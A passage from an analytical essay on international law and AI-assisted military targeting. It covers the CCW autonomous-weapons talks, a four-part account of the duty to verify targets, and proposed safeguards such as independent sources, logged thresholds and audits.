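The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. From 2023 its expert group had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracked growing support for using the group's text as a basis for negotiations.

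The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. A Peruvian ambassador offered a slower timetable, to 2028. Outside the CCW, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

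The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia also rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

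The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose statement appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), called it a significant step forward. The Swiss view is reasonable, because drafting an instrument goes further than drafting elements of one. But a single state can stop the result from becoming law. The mandate also concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so even a binding protocol in 2028 would probably leave out software whose targets a person approves.

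### The four parts of target verification

Existing law may therefore be more useful against bad machine identifications than the definitions under discussion. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". To verify something is to establish it from evidence, and Sari divides the work into four parts:

1. Information gathering means collecting facts about a possible target and its surroundings.
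2. Reliability assessment means judging how far to trust those facts.
3. Legal characterisation means deciding whether the facts make the person or object a lawful target.
4. Individuation means confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one those facts describe.

NATO's procedures spread these tasks over several stages. Staff collect intelligence in a target folder and test its quality. Lawyers and commanders then decide whether the target is lawful, and troops make a final identification just before attacking. The legal decision concerns the target as the folder describes it, and may come weeks before the strike. Danish and Norwegian military manuals therefore state that putting someone or something on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. The British manual requires constant review of such lists.

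Sari concludes that the duty lasts until the individual target has been identified. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the screen is a launcher or a lorry.

This is a problem for the ICRC's position. If only people may make the legal decisions, and must make them before activation, they have to verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. Sari argues that this requirement would logically make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The ICRC could answer that in a stretch of sea where only enemy warships sail, a commander can know in advance that any target the weapon finds will be lawful, but that answer is much weaker for a town.

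Sari would instead let machines do some of the verification. He accepts that a machine could do all four parts if it can do them well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. But he thinks the law requires people to do any part they can feasibly do with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal.

The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon aborts the attack. People decide beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how certain a match must be. The signal the Harpy looks for is also what makes the radar a target.

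The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets from learned images. Normally the pilot assigns one target to each bomb. Sari imagines sending a similar weapon to search an area for several types of vehicle. It would have to judge vehicles by appearance, which is only a proxy for what they are, choose among those it found and track its choice until impact. People would still have decided which types of vehicle were lawful targets, but the machine would do much more to establish what each vehicle was.

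### Three cases

Sari's four parts can also be applied to systems outside the autonomous-weapon definitions. The table shows who does each part in three such cases.

| Part of the duty | Reviewer who sees only a score | Drone sent to find one face | Person-approved strike on a machine-made listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Program | Staff build the file, and the drone's camera adds images | Program |
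| Reliability assessment | Nobody, unless staff have tested the program | Staff set the match threshold, and software applies it | Staff, if they examine the sources |
| Legal characterisation | Reviewer on paper, but mostly whoever chose the features and training data | Lawyers and a commander, before launch | Lawyers and a commander, from the file |
| Individuation | Tracking software or the strike crew | Drone | Strike crew |

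A reviewer who sees only "militant, 87 out of 100" contributes almost nothing to verification. If nothing on the screen could have shown that the person was a civilian, the approval did not verify anything, and whether the attack was lawful depends on what other people had checked and whether they could feasibly have done more. The operator of a Harpy never sees the radar it destroys, but contributes more by deciding what counts as a target and how certain the identification must be. Yet the UN draft would regulate the Harpy but not the program the reviewer uses.

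A drone searching for a particular man's face chooses whom to kill without further approval. But the UN draft seems to exclude such a drone, because it leaves out systems whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets". The American directive would probably treat the drone as semi-autonomous, since an operator selected the man. Sari defends the UN exclusion with the example of a weapon sent to a known target in a known place, but that weapon has nothing to choose between, while a drone searching a town has thousands of faces to choose from.

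Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone searching a town for a wanted man scans 5,000 faces and wrongly matches one in every 10,000. The man has an even chance of being in town, and if he is, the software recognises him nine times out of ten. Each search then produces an average of 0.45 correct matches and 0.5 wrong ones, so more than half of the people it matches will be strangers. The commander's legal decision could also go out of date during the flight, because the man could surrender and face recognition would not detect it.

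A person-approved strike on a machine-made listing may be less safe than it looks. Lawyers, commanders and a crew all take part, but the crew may confirm only that the building below is the listed one. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, points out that troops can sometimes establish positive identification from a single source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. The same problem arose at Minab, although people made that listing. The missiles could hit exactly the listed building and still hit a school. On Sari's analysis, someone still had a duty, despite the listing, to make sure that the building's use had not changed.

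Assessing reliability is the easiest step to lose in such a chain. A file may contain three reports against a man without showing that all three came from the same intercepted call. Sari also considers this step harder to automate than the search for targets, because it usually depends on qualitative judgement.

### Proposed requirements

Armies could adopt several safeguards in their own orders without waiting for a treaty. The most useful is probably requiring a second, independent source for every machine identification. The Danish manual already calls for several types of information, preferably independent ones. Israel had a similar requirement for Lavender but reportedly relaxed it at the start of the war.

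A source counts as independent only if it can contradict the machine when the machine is wrong. Suppose a program lists 100 people, ten of whom are civilians. An independent check removes six of the civilians, but also drops five real fighters for lack of confirmation. That leaves 85 fighters and four civilians, an error rate of 4.5 per cent. If the second source is another report drawn from the same phone records, the check might remove only one civilian. If it also dropped five fighters, the error rate would be 9.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on the original list.

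Another proposal would have a commander approve and log each threshold. National standards of certainty differ widely. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain's manual gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Taken literally and alone, the Norwegian standard could allow a list on which almost half the names were wrong. Sari thinks any fixed figure is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military value of the target and the danger of misidentifying it. That is a good reason to have a commander choose the threshold instead of an engineer.

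The commander would also need to know what the score means. The commander can treat a score of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that someone is a fighter only if staff have checked a sample of people with that score and found that about nine in ten were fighters. The log should include the sample and its date, and staff should take a new sample when the threshold or the population's behaviour changes. Such a log would have recorded who lowered Lavender's threshold each time, and why.

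Minimum review times are simpler but weaker. If the minimum had been five seconds, B.'s reported 20 seconds would have been four times what the law required. A 15-minute minimum would do more, but a reviewer who sees only a score could let the time pass without checking anything. The West Point cadets did better in ten seconds because they had something to check.

A limit on the number of approvals per shift might work better. A reviewer allowed 30 approvals in a ten-hour shift would have an average of 20 minutes for each, and could spend two minutes on an obvious tank and an hour on a doubtful house. Commanders could get more approvals by adding reviewers, but each new reviewer would also have time to examine the targets.

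Audits would show whether these rules were working. The UN draft says that the critical functions of autonomous weapons should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the same standard could apply to targeting software. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review new weapons and methods of warfare for legality. The lawyer Klaudia Klonowska has argued that these reviews should include some decision-support systems.

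A review before purchase would miss errors that appear later, when officers change a threshold or the enemy changes its habits, so auditors would also have to plant false targets to see how many the reviewers catch, and investigate a random sample of strikes. They would need the power to suspend a program whose error rate rose above an agreed limit, and they should not report to the people who want more targets. Secrecy would remain a weakness, because only the army could act on classified findings.

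"Meaningful human command" focuses on the orders given beforehand rather than the moment of approval. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, uses the phrase in a 2023 paper that compares such orders with the directives patients write about their future medical care. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before an operation, setting out what a system may do and under what conditions, and would take responsibility for it. This approach suits weapons that must act too fast for anyone to follow.

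The directive could set the categories of target, the area, the period, the threshold for identification and the circumstances in which the system must stop. It would state the commander's part in verification and give investigators a written record. But an advance order cannot establish who is in a particular house on a particular night, so it could only require the system or a person to find out before the strike.

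### Speed, rivals and better machines

The usual objection to these safeguards is that they take too long, which is true for a ship facing an incoming missile. Sari notes that human checks can slow an attack until its military advantage is nearly gone, and he thinks the law does not require them when the burden they impose plainly outweighs the protection they offer.

The argument is much weaker for targets that can wait, such as buildings and, often, low-ranking men at home. Commanders may also cause the haste themselves by demanding more targets a day than their staff can check. A sensible rule would set stricter requirements for planned strikes than for self-defence, and would not let commanders treat a shortage of reviewers as an emergency.

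A related worry is that an enemy who accepts no limits will strike first. Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a state uses a human approval step, because a drone looks the same with that step switched off. A treaty could therefore restrain honest states more than others, which some governments have good reason to fear.

But stricter identification would burden armies more in some wars than in others. When armies fight each other, many targets are radars, tanks and missile launchers, whose signals or appearance are almost enough to establish whether they may be attacked, and a second source may already be available. The requirements would slow an army most when it was looking for fighters in plain clothes, often in wars where its opponent has no comparable targeting software. Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties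 to civilians.

The most serious objection is that machines may identify targets better than people do. Analysts, not software, misread a whole day of errands in Kabul, and B. trusted Lavender more than he trusted a grieving soldier. If a program makes five mistakes per 100 identifications and analysts make 15, requiring analysts to identify targets would kill more civilians.

Sari's approach is compatible with this, because he judges machines by whether they can do each part of the duty as well as the law requires of people. But no army has published a comparison that would settle the matter. A fair comparison would test people and programs on the same cases, including hard ones, and check their answers against independent evidence of who the targets were.

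Human review can protect civilians even if the machine is more accurate than the reviewers. If reviewers can only remove names from the machine's list, their mistakes cannot add a civilian to it. Suppose a list of 100 includes five civilians, and reviewers remove two of them along with ten fighters. Three civilians remain, and the army has missed ten men it could lawfully have attacked, who may go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. Commanders would undo the protection if they lowered the machine's threshold to refill the list.
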